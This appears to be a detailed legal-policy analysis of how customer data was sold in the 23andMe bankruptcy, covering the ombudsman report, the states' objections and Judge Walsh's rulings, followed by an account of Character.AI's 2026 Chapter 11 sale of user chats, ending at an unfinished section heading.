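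The company gave in on 29 April. On 6 May the U.S. Trustee appointed Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis. The dispute had taken six weeks, and the first auction ended ten days after his appointment, so Regeneron and the other bidders made their offers without knowing what he would recommend.

### Richards's report

Richards filed a report of more than 200 pages on 11 June, two days before the final round. He called 23andMe's records "one of the most — if not the most — sensitive collections of data" that anyone had tried to sell in bankruptcy.

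Richards could not say with certainty whether the sale was consistent with 23andMe's privacy policy. In every version of the policy since 2007, the company had told customers that it might transfer their information in a merger or a sale of its assets. It added the word "bankruptcy" in June 2022, and millions of customers had not logged in since. Richards also counted promises elsewhere on the website as part of the policy. One page displayed "Your privacy comes first" in very large type, and he thought people were far more likely to notice this than a clause deep in a document that 23andMe had revised 22 times.

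The consumer privacy ombudsman could not conclude that the sale would be lawful without customers' consent. His main concern was state laws that require a genetic testing company to get express consent before it transfers a customer's data. He accepted that the research had value, but judged that without consent the drawbacks for customers would outweigh it.

The law firm Loeb & Loeb, in *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025), called the report "a conclusion searching for supporting facts." It argued that customers had no reason to see a sale in bankruptcy as different from an ordinary merger, and that Richards had not considered whether a buyer who kept all of 23andMe's promises would be honouring the policy. The second criticism is fair. On the first, a solvent company can reject a buyer it distrusts more easily than a bankrupt one, which must consider its duty to creditors. Richards was surely right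 that few customers understood the clause, but few understand any privacy policy, so his reasoning would require consent for almost every sale of customer data.

He proposed three ways to protect customers, starting with the one he preferred. They differ most in how they treat customers who never reply, likely a large group because so many had stopped logging in.

| Richards's proposal | What happens if a customer never replies |
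|---|---|
| Consent before transfer | The buyer never receives the data |
| Consent before use | The buyer holds the data but cannot use it |
| Notice of the sale and of the right to delete | The buyer receives the data and can use it |

Richards warned that the third option would protect customers much less than the other two. He also wanted the buyer to promise not to use genetic data against customers' best interests. He proposed that customers' consent to research end when they died, unless they had chosen to donate their data to science, and that their next of kin be able to delete the data.

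### What TTAM promised

When TTAM won the auction, 23andMe (2025) announced that the buyer had made binding commitments on privacy. TTAM and a group of states revised the terms on 19 June, and the sale order made them compulsory. Several of the promises were things 23andMe already did.

TTAM agreed to adopt the privacy policy that was in force when 23andMe filed for bankruptcy, but it can change that policy later. Under the sale order, TTAM must tell customers before it uses their data for a new purpose, and it needs their consent only where privacy law requires it. RadioShack's buyer had accepted a stricter rule for a mailing list, under which material changes to the privacy policy applied only to customers who opted in. Some states' genetic privacy laws do require consent for new uses.

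**Deletion.** Customers keep the right to delete their accounts and data "in perpetuity", and can withdraw from research at any time. 23andMe already offered both, but a later owner could have ended them. TTAM must have an outside auditor check its security every year, including whether it carries out deletion requests, and must give state regulators a summary if they ask. Given the complaints about deletion, the audit may matter more to customers than the promise to allow deletion.

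TTAM agreed not to share personal information with insurance companies. 23andMe had promised on its website only that it would not give insurers genetic data without the customer's explicit consent.

If TTAM goes bankrupt or changes hands, it can sell or transfer the genetic data only to a qualified US organisation that adopts its privacy policies and obeys the law. This restriction resembles the "Qualified Buyer" condition in the Toysmart settlement. It also applies to a change of control, which the RadioShack settlement may not have covered. But a future seller could argue, as 23andMe did about its own sale, that a change of ownership transfers no data.

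TTAM promised to set up a privacy advisory board within 90 days of closing. Walsh's opinion describes a board that would "ensure compliance" with privacy law. TTAM, by then called 23andMe Research Institute (2025), announced the board on 30 October and described its job as giving "strategic guidance", a much weaker role.

Customers can get two years of free identity-theft monitoring from Experian, a credit bureau. It could alert them to a fraudulent loan, but it doesn't help someone whose genetic results have leaked.

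TTAM also agreed to follow privacy laws that exempt non-profits. The states had asked for this on 9 June because a sale to a non-profit could otherwise have left customers with fewer legal protections than before. Branch was still suspicious in *Public Citizen Urges California AG to Investigate Former 23andMe CEO's Acquisition*, and called TTAM a "purportedly non-profit vehicle" for Wojcicki to buy back the data. Wojcicki has a great deal of control over TTAM as its chief executive, its funder and one of its three directors.

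A settlement over the 2023 breach would likely have included many of these security terms even if 23andMe had not gone bankrupt, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison reaches multistate settlement of bankruptcy claims against 23andMe* (2026). The 42 attorneys general who investigated the breach eventually settled their claims for $18 million, a sum limited by what the estate could pay, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Multistate Settlement of Bankruptcy Claims Against 23andMe* (2026).

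### Which states dropped out

On 18 June, the first day of the sale hearing, 17 states and the District of Columbia told Walsh that they no longer opposed the sale to TTAM. Nine more states joined them the next day. They argued that Wojcicki's organisation was not really an outsider and that the data would stay where it was (Privacy Daily, *More States Signal Their Approval of 23andMe Sale*, 2025). They still maintained that 23andMe had no right to sell genetic data to a third party without each customer's consent, and they kept the right to object if the deal failed and Regeneron replaced TTAM.

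23andMe auctioned its customers' genetic data and TTAM was the highest bidder, but Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, then claimed to have stopped the company from "auctioning off Missourians' private genetic data to the highest bidder" (the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Secures Privacy Protections In Sale Of 23andMe* (2025)). The states had won conditions on the sale and a buyer they trusted more than Regeneron.

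Delaware and Alaska settled separately. Delaware said the sale might violate its genetic privacy laws but chose not to oppose it. Alaska got something close to Richards's second proposal. TTAM agreed to lock the accounts of Alaskans who had not consented to research and to keep their data from everyone unless they opted in within 12 months. Alaska's terms show that a buyer could accept a consent requirement for some customers, but the state has so few people that the terms are weak evidence of whether TTAM would have accepted one nationwide.

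California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah continued to oppose the sale, arguing that their genetic privacy statutes required every customer's express consent. Walsh approved it over their objections on 27 June, after 23andMe restructured the sale to pass the data through a new subsidiary. The improvements TTAM agreed to on 19 June applied only to residents of the states that settled that day, so customers in these five states did not get them.

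## The 23andMe ruling on state privacy law

Because of settlements, the judges in the Toysmart and RadioShack cases never decided whether state law could block a sale of customer data. Five states held out against 23andMe, and Judge Walsh of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri agreed with them that a bankrupt company must obey state privacy law when it sells customers' data. But he found that this sale broke none of their laws, largely because of how 23andMe's lawyers had structured it.

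### Preemption

23andMe and TTAM first argued that the Bankruptcy Code, as federal law, preempted state limits on selling personal data, meaning that it displaced any that conflicted with it. If they were right, the court did not need to work out what those limits were. Walsh wrote that the preemption question appeared to be "an issue of first impression", meaning that no court had ruled on it. He knew of only one other bankruptcy sale of genetic data, by the genetics company Invitae in 2024, and nobody had objected to that sale on privacy grounds.

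The Code has no general rule on whether a debtor must follow state law when it sells property. Three provisions deal with parts of the question:

- Section 541(c) overrides state restrictions on transfer when property passes from the company into the bankruptcy estate. It does not cover sales out of the estate.
- Section 363(l) does cover sales, but it overrides only rules that take property away from an owner because the owner is insolvent or bankrupt.
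- Section 363(d)(1) requires a debtor to follow the ordinary law on transfers, but only if the debtor is a non-profit.

23andMe was a for-profit company selling estate property, and the state laws applied to solvent and bankrupt sellers alike. None of the three provisions settled the question, so Walsh turned to precedent.

Courts generally understand *Board of Trade v. Johnson*, a 1924 Supreme Court decision, to mean that a bankruptcy trustee could not sell a seat on a commodities exchange without following the exchange's rules. In *Schauer* (1987), a farm cooperative had issued certificates to the debtors, and the trustee wanted to sell them without the board consent that the cooperative's bylaws required. The Eighth Circuit, the appeals court above Walsh, held that section 363(b)(1) gave the trustee no express authority to ignore restrictions in state law and contracts. Both cases involved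 private rules, but later courts applied the same principle to statutes, such as laws against selling the right to sue. One of those decisions came from the Third Circuit, whose rulings bind the bankruptcy court in Delaware.

A bankruptcy estate gets only what the company had, including any limits on selling it. Walsh added that general laws also restrict sales of firearms, bald eagles and human organs, and that nothing in the Bankruptcy Code suggests Congress meant to exempt bankrupt sellers from those laws.

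23andMe accepted this for other kinds of property but argued that personal data was different. Section 363(b)(1) gives two routes for selling PII. Subparagraph (A) covers sales consistent with the company's privacy policy, and subparagraph (B) covers sales approved after an ombudsman's review. Only (B) mentions other law, so 23andMe argued that a company whose policy allowed the sale could ignore state privacy law.

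Walsh gave four reasons for rejecting this. Section 363(b)(1) restricts the power to sell, and a debtor that satisfies the restriction must still meet every other legal requirement. Congress wrote the rule for non-profits in the same 2005 act, and could easily have added an exemption for personal data there. A House committee report stated that the new section "does not preempt applicable nonbankruptcy law", although Walsh warned that such reports can be unreliable. Finally, the theory would let a bankrupt company with a loose enough policy sell customer records to a convicted identity thief, or reveal what people had watched on a streaming service, even in a state that banned both.

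A footnote pointed out another odd result. Under 23andMe's theory, a company like Larkspur, whose policy bans most transfers but allows a sale of the business, could ignore state law, while a company that had never published a policy would have to obey it. *The 23andMe Court Got It Right; Is that Wrong?* (2025), a post on the bankruptcy scholars' blog Credit Slips, called the argument "hyperliteralist". The blogger knew of no one who had made the argument before.

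Walsh left room for preemption in narrower cases, such as when a debtor could not possibly follow a state rule or when the rule directly frustrated a clear aim of Congress.

### Which privacy policy counted

After the preemption ruling, the meaning of 23andMe's privacy policy mattered mainly for deciding whether the company had needed an ombudsman. Richards had argued that the policy could differ from customer to customer, depending on the terms in force when each one signed up, and that it included promises elsewhere on the website. Walsh held instead that the policy meant the formal document, as a lawyer would understand it, in the version current on the day of the bankruptcy filing. A judge has to decide quickly whether to appoint an ombudsman and could hardly study years of old policies and web pages first, since that is the ombudsman's job.

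A company could get around this rule by loosening its privacy policy the day before it files for bankruptcy. Walsh quoted Christopher Bradley, a judge and legal scholar, who had called the provision "an invitation for mischief". But because state law applied whatever the policy allowed, Walsh thought a company could gain little from doing this beyond avoiding an ombudsman, and a suspicious judge could appoint one anyway.

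The sale clause in 23andMe's main policy, the Privacy Statement, did not mention bankruptcy until 2022. Richards and the states thought this was important, but Walsh did not, because a sale of the whole business is much the same transaction whether or not the seller is bankrupt.

California had a better argument about its own residents. Until December 2022, 23andMe's privacy notice for Californians said in bold type that "we do not sell your Personal Information". The company then replaced this with wording about a right to opt out of sales. California argued that the newer notices violated state law and were void, which would have left the old promise in force. Walsh answered that an unlawful policy is still a policy, just as a construction firm that hires only men has a hiring policy. He concluded that the documents in effect in March 2025 either allowed the sale or did not prohibit it.

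Walsh did not have to weigh the sale clause against 23andMe's assurances that customers controlled their data, because under his rule the assurances on other web pages were not part of the policy. Older versions of the Privacy Statement contained both a summary assuring customers that the company did not sell their individual data without explicit consent and a passage allowing it to do so in a sale of assets. He wrote that he would have approved the sale under those versions too.

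The assurances would have mattered more if the states had accused 23andMe of deceiving its customers, as they had accused RadioShack. In their joint objection, state attorneys general argued that the company's promises gave customers a reasonable expectation of control. But Walsh noted that the states had not pursued a claim under deceptive trade practices laws, so he did not decide whether making those promises and then selling the data was deceptive.

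### Three ways to sell the company

The purchase agreement of 13 June allowed 23andMe and TTAM to reach almost the same result in three ways.

| Structure | What happens to the data | Does the customer have to consent, according to Walsh? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sale | 23andMe sells it to TTAM or a company TTAM chooses | Not decided, but most likely of the three |
| Sale through a subsidiary | 23andMe sells it to a new subsidiary, then sells the subsidiary to TTAM | No |
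| Reorganisation plan | It stays with 23andMe, and TTAM becomes 23andMe's owner | No |

On 14 June, 23andMe chose to sell through a subsidiary. It would create an empty company, called Newco, and sell it the business and the data in exchange for a promissory note due when Newco was sold. 23andMe would then sell its entire stake in Newco to TTAM, and the data would stay with Newco.

Under a reorganisation plan, by contrast, the data would have stayed with the same company. But creditors would have had to vote on the plan, which would have taken several months to prepare. 23andMe estimated the cost at $20 million or more, which Walsh found plausible although he had no direct evidence for it. TTAM's extra privacy promises would not have applied.

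The states argued that 23andMe was using the subsidiary to avoid asking customers for consent. "It has always been a sale of DNA to a third party," California's lawyer, Bernard Eskandari, told the court in July (Insurance Journal, 2025).

### The consent statutes

California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah require a DNA testing company to get a customer's "separate express consent" before transferring or disclosing genetic data. The customer has to respond to a notice about the disclosure, so ticking a box at sign-up is not enough.

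Walsh first asked whether anyone would disclose the data, which he took to mean making it known. TTAM planned to keep 23andMe's staff, and no one new would get access to the data, so he found no disclosure. He did find a transfer, because transferring something means parting with an interest in it, and 23andMe would do that by selling the data to Newco.

He then had to decide whether Newco was a recipient the statutes cover. Four require consent for a transfer to any "person" except vendors and service providers, and California's requires it for a transfer to a "third party". In legal usage, "person" often includes companies.

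Walsh thought that reading "person" literally would produce absurd results. An employee is also a person, so a testing company would need every customer's consent before a newly hired technician could open a file. If the statutes contain an unwritten exception for employees, they might also contain one for subsidiaries. He imagined one company that moves Californians' data into a subsidiary to buy an expensive encryption licence for that data alone, and another that hires all its staff through a payroll subsidiary. Requiring consent in such cases would lock companies into the structure they had when the statute took effect.

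Even with the exception, a company would still need consent to give genetic data to an affiliate that markets drugs. Walsh applied the exception to transfers that keep a business going, improve it or protect privacy, "with no adverse effect on customers". He concluded that the sale to Newco qualified because it would let the same business continue under a new owner with better privacy terms. The later sale of Newco to TTAM needed no consent because none of the five statutes regulates who may own a testing company.

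California also pointed out that its general privacy law expressly treats some affiliates as part of a business while its genetic privacy law does not, which suggested that legislators had left affiliates out deliberately. Walsh replied that "third party" ordinarily excludes affiliates. He added that California's reading would let a testing company advertise a subsidiary's products while telling customers that it had not vetted them.

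Credit Slips supported the result but called this the weakest part of the reasoning. Walsh had shown that the statutes must have some unwritten exceptions, but that does not prove that this transfer falls within one. According to the post, an appeals judge who read the statutes more literally might have disagreed.

His examples also differ from the sale because the subsidiary in each one stays under the same ultimate owner, whereas 23andMe was creating Newco in order to sell it. The states asked Walsh to treat the two steps as a single sale for this reason, but he did not think that would help. He wrote that the business would end up with TTAM under any of the three structures, so he could not determine from the result alone whether the parties had broken the law along the way.

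His stronger answer was that the statutes don't restrict changes in a company's ownership. A buyer that acquired all of 23andMe's shares before the bankruptcy would have gained control of the same DNA without asking any customer for consent. The states were trying to use a rule about transferring data to control who owned the company that held it.

The ruling may also depend on who the buyer was. Walsh repeatedly relied on the fact that a co-founder would run the same business with the same staff and policies. He did not rule on the backup sale to Regeneron.

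### The property right in Texas

Besides requiring consent, Texas law gives people "a property right in" the DNA samples they send to a testing company and in the results, along with "exclusive control" over how the company uses, discloses or destroys them.

Texas argued that 23andMe was selling its customers' property. Walsh answered that the company was selling only its own interest, and that any Texan who owned a sample before the sale would still own it afterwards. Texas also argued that a company violates an owner's exclusive control whenever it discloses her results without her permission. Walsh had already found that there would be no disclosure, but he also rejected the argument itself on two grounds.

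Another section of the same Texas statute requires consent for certain disclosures but exempts those to vendors. That section would have been unnecessary if the property right already banned every disclosure without consent. Walsh also reasoned that a person does not exercise control by doing nothing. An air traffic controller has the right to redirect a plane, he wrote, but the pilot stays on course until the controller gives an instruction. A customer could likewise exercise control over her data by deleting her account.

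Cybersecurity Law Report's *23andMe Sale Decision Offers Lessons for Privacy Lawyers and State AGs* called this a "striking argument about DNA property rights". It fits badly with how people usually think of property. Someone who borrows a neighbour's car without asking can't excuse himself by saying the neighbour never objected. The argument from the rest of the statute is more convincing and was probably enough to defeat Texas without the air traffic controller.

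Walsh's interpretation turns the Texas property right into something close to a right to opt out, which is of little use to people who have lost their passwords, ignore the company's emails or have died. He acknowledged elsewhere in the opinion that some customers would probably prefer not to deal with TTAM but could not delete their accounts.

The larger group of states argued more broadly in their joint objection that everyone has a common-law right to control their own saliva, DNA and health data, even in a state with no genetic privacy statute. They filed a separate complaint asking the court to declare how much of this material and data the estate owned. They also cited a Florida statute that can make it a felony to sell someone's DNA results without express consent. Florida was no longer actively opposing the sale by the time of the ruling, and Walsh did not rule on the common-law claim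 or the Florida statute.

### Section 959(b) and the other objections

Section 959(b) of Title 28, the federal judicial code, requires a company in bankruptcy to manage and operate its property according to state law. California, Tennessee and Texas argued that the sale would violate this requirement. Walsh had already found no violation of state law. He added that section 959(b) covers running a business, not selling its assets outside the ordinary course of business. That distinction has little practical effect because his preemption ruling applies state law to the sale anyway.

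He rejected the remaining objections more briefly.

| Objection | Raised by | Walsh's answer |
|---|---|---|
| State fines for the sale could use up the money meant for creditors | California | The sale does not violate California law |
| The sale is a reorganisation plan in disguise | California, Texas | It produces cash, and a later plan will decide who gets it |
| Selling the assets to Newco for a note is a fraudulent transfer | California, Texas | Creditors gain, and 23andMe's stake in Newco rises in value |
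| The sale to Newco should not have section 363(m)'s protection on appeal | California | It is a necessary part of a sale made in good faith |
| The court has no jurisdiction over the two-step sale | Texas | The assets and Newco both belong to the estate when 23andMe sells them |
| Texas had too little notice of the subsidiary structure | Texas | TTAM's agreement had included it since 19 May |
| TTAM would use the DNA for a new purpose | Utah | TTAM would run the same service |

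### Why customers did not have to opt in

Richards had recommended asking customers for consent even if no law required it. Judge Walsh of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri assumed, without deciding, that he could require this, and gave three reasons for not doing so.

The judge thought the sale would change too little to justify requiring customers' consent. They would deal with the same business under the same privacy policy, and many would not understand the request.

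He also feared that TTAM would back out of the purchase. 23andMe had represented in the purchase agreement that no court had materially restricted the use of the data, and a consent requirement might have made that untrue. Wojcicki testified that the customers in California and Texas alone amounted to about three years of growth.

If customer consent had been required, 23andMe could have switched to a reorganisation plan, which did not need it. Customers would then have lost TTAM's extra promises, the estate would have lost perhaps $20 million, and customers still would not have been asked for consent. Walsh wrote that the states had given no persuasive reason to prefer this outcome.

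If the plan was a realistic fallback, TTAM's threat to walk away was less serious. A consent requirement would have risked several months' delay and under 7% of the $305 million price, but probably not the whole deal. Walsh accepted that the fallback considerably reduced the danger, but warned that the estate might be unable to afford the delay, in which case the company would move to Chapter 7 liquidation.

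The point about the plan is the most persuasive of the three, but it also gives future sellers a way to resist any request for consent. A seller and buyer can write an alternative structure into their contract, then tell the judge that requiring consent would be futile because they would use the alternative. This threat works only if the company has enough money to last until creditors vote.

Walsh also declined to require TTAM to act in its customers' best interests, because he could not set up a system to enforce such a duty. He called a sale of genetic data "a scary proposition" in the abstract and accepted that reasonable people might want to ban it, but he thought legislators should decide that.

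### Stays and appeals

Before the ruling, Texas sought a temporary restraining order to stop the sale. Walsh refused on 18 June because he had not yet approved anything, according to Bloomberg Tax's *23andMe Bankruptcy Judge Rejects Texas Effort to Halt Data Sale* (2025). Bankruptcy rules normally delay a sale order for 14 days, which would have given the states time to seek a stay after Walsh approved the sale. 23andMe, which was losing money daily, asked him to waive the delay, but he shortened it to ten days, ending on 7 July.

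California wanted to keep its residents' data out of the transfer while it appealed. It counted about 1.8 million Californian profiles among the roughly 10 million that 23andMe held. The company told the court that leaving them out would effectively prevent the sale.

Walsh refused the stay on 7 July. He found that California's appeal would probably fail on standing alone, as Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Judge Denies California Bid to Pause State Data Transfer* (2025) reported. Standing is the right to bring a case or an appeal. In his earlier opinion, Walsh had questioned whether the states had it, citing the limit on appeals in Rule 2018(b). That limit gives states a strong reason to settle before the ruling, as most had.

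The federal district court paused the sale for a few days while Judge Matthew Schelp considered California's request for a stay. He denied the request on 10 July, finding no evidence that Walsh had abused his discretion (Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Sale to Proceed as California Continues Appeal*, 2025). He thought it reasonable to conclude that Californians would not be harmed, since they could delete their data, and he worried that a stay could derail the sale and hurt creditors and shareholders (iTiger's *US judge won't block 23andMe bankruptcy sale to co-founder*).

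Schelp extended the pause until just before midnight on 11 July so that California could go to the Eighth Circuit. The appeals court denied California's emergency motion, the pause expired, and the sale closed, according to *23andMe Wins Eighth Circuit Decision Allowing Sale to Move Forward*, by the company's lawyers at Paul, Weiss.

California dropped its Eighth Circuit appeal on 11 August (Bloomberg Law, *California Drops Appeal of 23andMe's Genetic Data Asset Sale*, 2025), so the court never ruled on whether Walsh had interpreted the statutes correctly. His opinion may persuade other judges but does not bind them, and the courts of the five states could interpret their own statutes differently.

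### Bills in Congress

Senators John Cornyn, Amy Klobuchar and Chuck Grassley had introduced a bill about such sales on 22 May 2025, a month before the ruling. The U.S. Senate's *Don't Sell My DNA Act* (2025) would make four changes to the Bankruptcy Code:

- It would add genetic information to the definition of PII.
- A court could not approve a use, sale or lease of genetic information unless "all affected persons, including non-parties," had consented in writing after the bankruptcy began.
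- Each person whose genetic information was for sale would have to receive written notice beforehand.
- A company in Chapter 11 would have to delete any genetic information that it did not sell, lease or otherwise dispose of under section 363.

The changes would also apply to cases under way when the bill became law. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ben Cline introduced a House version on 17 July, less than a week after the pause on the 23andMe sale expired (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Reps Lofgren and Cline Introduce Bipartisan Don't Sell My DNA Act* (2025)).

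The summary *Don't Sell My DNA Act* (2026), from Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office, says the definition of PII leaves a legal gap because it doesn't mention DNA. The gap made no difference in 23andMe's case, because Walsh found that the company's electronic data "certainly qualifies as PII" and nobody argued that he should treat the saliva samples differently.

The consent rule would be a much bigger change, but it might not have stopped the 23andMe sale. The Senate bill puts it at the end of section 363(b)(1)(B), which deals with sales that conflict with a privacy policy. Since Walsh found that 23andMe's policy allowed the sale, the company could have argued that it was selling under subparagraph (A) and did not need consent. However, the rule's broad wording, "no use, sale, or lease shall be approved", suggests that consent would be needed under either subparagraph. The sponsors could remove the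 doubt by putting the rule in its own subsection.

The deletion rule has the opposite problem. If 23andMe had reorganised and kept its genetic data instead of selling it under section 363, the bill, read literally, would have required the company to destroy the database its business depended on. The bill also calls for deletion by methods "proscribed by the court", which means forbidden. The drafters presumably meant "prescribed".

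In *Written Testimony of Brook Gotberg*, submitted for a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on 11 June, Gotberg (2025) opposed any privacy rule that applied only in bankruptcy. Gotberg, a law professor at Brigham Young University, argued that a struggling company that could not sell its data in bankruptcy would sell it outside bankruptcy, where no judge reviews the deal and customers may never hear about it. She recommended general limits on selling personal data, a fixed penalty for violations and a small set of standard privacy policies that people could learn to recognise.

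Walsh's preemption ruling strengthens her case for general laws, because it means they also bind companies in bankruptcy. But the five states already had general laws, and 23andMe satisfied them by selling a subsidiary. To guarantee customers a say, a legislature would have to require consent when a testing company changes owners, as well as when it transfers data. Walsh suggested that one reason the states had not done this is that it could make it harder for young companies to raise money from investors.

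Neither bill had made much progress by late 2026. PolicySoup's *Don't Sell My DNA Act*, a page on a legislation-tracking site, showed the House bill with the Judiciary Committee in June, with no recorded activity. In late August, PolicyRisk's *Don't Sell My DNA Act* listed the Senate bill as introduced. If Congress does not pass the bills before its term ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

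## Character.AI from bankruptcy filing to auction, October to December 2026

In October 2026, fifteen months after the 23andMe sale closed, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 and put nearly everything it owned up for sale, including its users' conversations. By 2 December it had chosen two buyers. Disney would get a licence to some of the technology, and an investment fund's new company would get the platform and the chats.

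### The company and its users

Character Technologies, Inc. runs Character.AI, a website and app where people talk with AI characters. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office says in *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) that some characters portray celebrities, fictional figures or children's cartoon characters, and others can present themselves as therapists or doctors.

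According to a court filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026), the platform had 12 million monthly users worldwide, who typically spent two hours a day on it. The company holds chats from more than 21 million US accounts. Assuming one account per user, about 9 million of those accounts would be idle in a typical month even if every active user were American, and the owners of idle accounts are the least likely to hear about a sale.

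In October 2025, Character.AI announced a ban on open-ended chats for users under 18 (Fortune, 2025). Families had sued the company over teenagers' suicides and self-harm, and it settled several of those lawsuits in early 2026 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

A year after the ban, users who had declared an age under 18 still held about 2.1 million US accounts, according to Rijo's *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (2026). The ban was also voluntary, and North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, said the states worried that a new owner could reverse such limits, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

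### A year without a buyer

Character.AI had tried to find a buyer or partner for more than a year before it filed. A bank it hired in August 2025 approached about 28 possible buyers and investors and got one proposal, which the company considered unworkable. The company's next banker, Adam Dunayer, told the court that the possible buyers and investors had liked the product and its users but thought "the litigation and regulatory overhang" was too great, as Rijo reported in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (2026).

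Bankruptcy offered a way around that problem, because a court can let a buyer take a company's assets without its old lawsuits. This may be why bidders appeared within weeks of the filing. They also paid far less than the company's earlier valuation, which Faisal puts at more than $1 billion.

By October 2026, Character.AI was losing $8–9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). It owed more than $50 million and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In its announcement to users, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company instead blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds."

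In September, Character.AI was negotiating with Disney and one other party, and a committee of independent directors considered both proposals. Before the bankruptcy filing, Disney paid $7.5 million of its $20 million price and, according to Rijo, hired most of the company's staff.

### The filing and the first objections

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October and told users that it would wind the platform down if nobody offered to keep it running. It answered the question "What happens to user data and chats?" in the announcement by saying that its privacy policy still applied and that users could delete their accounts or export their data. It did not tell them that a buyer might receive their chats, though it said in the same announcement that it was selling "all or substantially all" of its assets.

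On 13 October, the company asked the court to approve rules for an auction with Disney as the stalking horse bidder. It wanted the sale hearing on 24 November, six weeks after the filing.

The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia responded on 14 October with a notice calling for privacy and child safety protections in any sale. Among other things, they wanted any buyer to honour users' existing opt-outs from certain uses of their data.

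Two of the states, Pennsylvania and Kentucky, also had a financial stake, as both were on the company's list of its 20 largest unsecured creditors. Pennsylvania had sued in May 2026 over a chatbot that presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist. Being listed as creditors could help the two states if anyone disputes their right to take part or appeal, a problem that hurt California in the 23andMe case.

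Some states objected to the auction rules on 23 October, and others joined over the following days. By the hearing, 40 states and the District of Columbia had objected, according to *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026).

On 27 October the U.S. Trustee objected, calling the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" and asking for a consumer privacy ombudsman. The company replied that the policy already allowed it to transfer user data, much as 23andMe had argued at first. Two days later, a minor identified only as A.D., one of the few users to address the court directly, filed a statement through a guardian.

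### The judge's first response

Judge Shannon heard the objections on 30 October and indicated that he would overrule them and approve the auction rules with some changes. He did not order the appointment of an ombudsman but encouraged the company to consider one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), which cites the legal news service MLex.

The revised rules still gave the states more time by moving the auction from 23 November to 1 December and the sale hearing to 3 and 4 December. The court later postponed the hearing further, to 7 and 8 December.

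The company also dropped a clause that would have treated creditors' silence as agreement to the sale. Consent is one ground for a sale free and clear of a creditor's interest, so anyone who missed the deadline might have lost the chance to argue that the buyer should take on an old obligation. Most objectors accepted the revised order's wording, but Florida did not.

Shannon signed the order on 4 November. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* gave 18 November as the general deadline for objections to the sale. This was six days before bids were due and 13 days before the auction, so people had to object before they could know who would win or on what terms.

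They could raise some new objections after the auction, such as to how the company had run it or to changes in a stalking horse's contract. But they could object to the winner's identity only if the winner had not been a stalking horse. Bidders therefore benefited from getting that status early, apart from the fee a stalking horse would receive if outbid.

### The ombudsman

On 18 November, Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, announced that he had secured a court-appointed ombudsman to review the sale of users' data, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026). Dozens of other attorneys general had asked for one, and the U.S. Trustee had wanted one too. The ombudsman is Lucy L. Thomson.

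According to Jackson's announcement, the court's order covers any sale involving user accounts, chat data, sensitive personal information, AI-related assets or the operation of the platform. Under the Bankruptcy Code, an ombudsman advises only on the sale of personally identifiable information, so Thomson's role is broader than usual. She can consider the AI models and how a buyer would run the site, and she does not have to decide first whether a conversation meets the Code's definition of such information.

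The ombudsman must file reports that identify privacy problems and propose protections before any sale goes ahead. On 30 November, the day before the auction, Jackson still described those reports as forthcoming. The bidders therefore probably set their prices without knowing what the ombudsman would recommend, as the first bidders for 23andMe had done.

Thomson also had little time. Rayfield's announcement came 19 days before the sale hearing, while Richards had taken five weeks to write his report on 23andMe. Richards covered one company's genetic database and privacy promises, whereas Thomson had to cover private conversations, children's accounts and AI models, for a buyer that did not exist until mid-November.

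### Disney's licence

The company ran one auction but made two separate deals, and only one of them includes user data.

| | Disney | Smirks and Pangs |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $20 million | $24.7 million in cash, and more than $32 million in total |
| What the buyer gets | A licence to certain technology, and certain legal claims | The website, apps, brand, AI models and contracts |
| User accounts and chats | None | Adults' accounts and chats |
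| Fee if outbid | $700,000 | $350,000 |

Disney's licence is perpetual but non-exclusive, so the platform's new owner can also use the technology. According to Faisal, the licence covers code for training AI models and keeping them safe, but not user data or finished models. Disney also gets the right to certain legal claims that belonged to Character.AI.

A rival bidder for the same assets had to offer at least $21.7 million, $1 million more than Disney's price and fee combined. Disney won at its original price of $20 million. Most of the people who built the technology had already gone to work for Disney, which may have deterred other bidders.

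The departure of Character.AI's staff also makes the other deal less like the 23andMe sale, where Judge Walsh relied on 23andMe's staff staying on. Whoever takes over Character.AI will need new staff for much of the work, and some of those new staff may need access to the chats.

### The bidder for the platform

On 5 November the company filed a 48-page template contract for prospective buyers of its remaining assets. It left the price blank and offered the assets as is. The contract contained none of the nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

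The company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a Delaware company formed the day before, as a stalking horse bidder for those assets on Saturday 14 November. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take over certain liabilities, as Rijo reported in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (2026).

For this it would get the website and apps, the brand, nine patents, all the AI models, and users' account information and chats. It would also get Character.AI's advertising and analytics data, and the accounts through which the company earned money from other companies' ads. The liabilities included "cure costs", the overdue payments a buyer must settle before taking over a bankrupt company's contracts.

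Under the auction rules, Smirks and Pangs would become the stalking horse without a hearing if nobody objected by 9 p.m. on 18 November. The company filed the signed contract on 16 November, so anyone who wanted to object had two days to read 60 pages and respond in writing with specific legal and factual reasons.

### What the contract required

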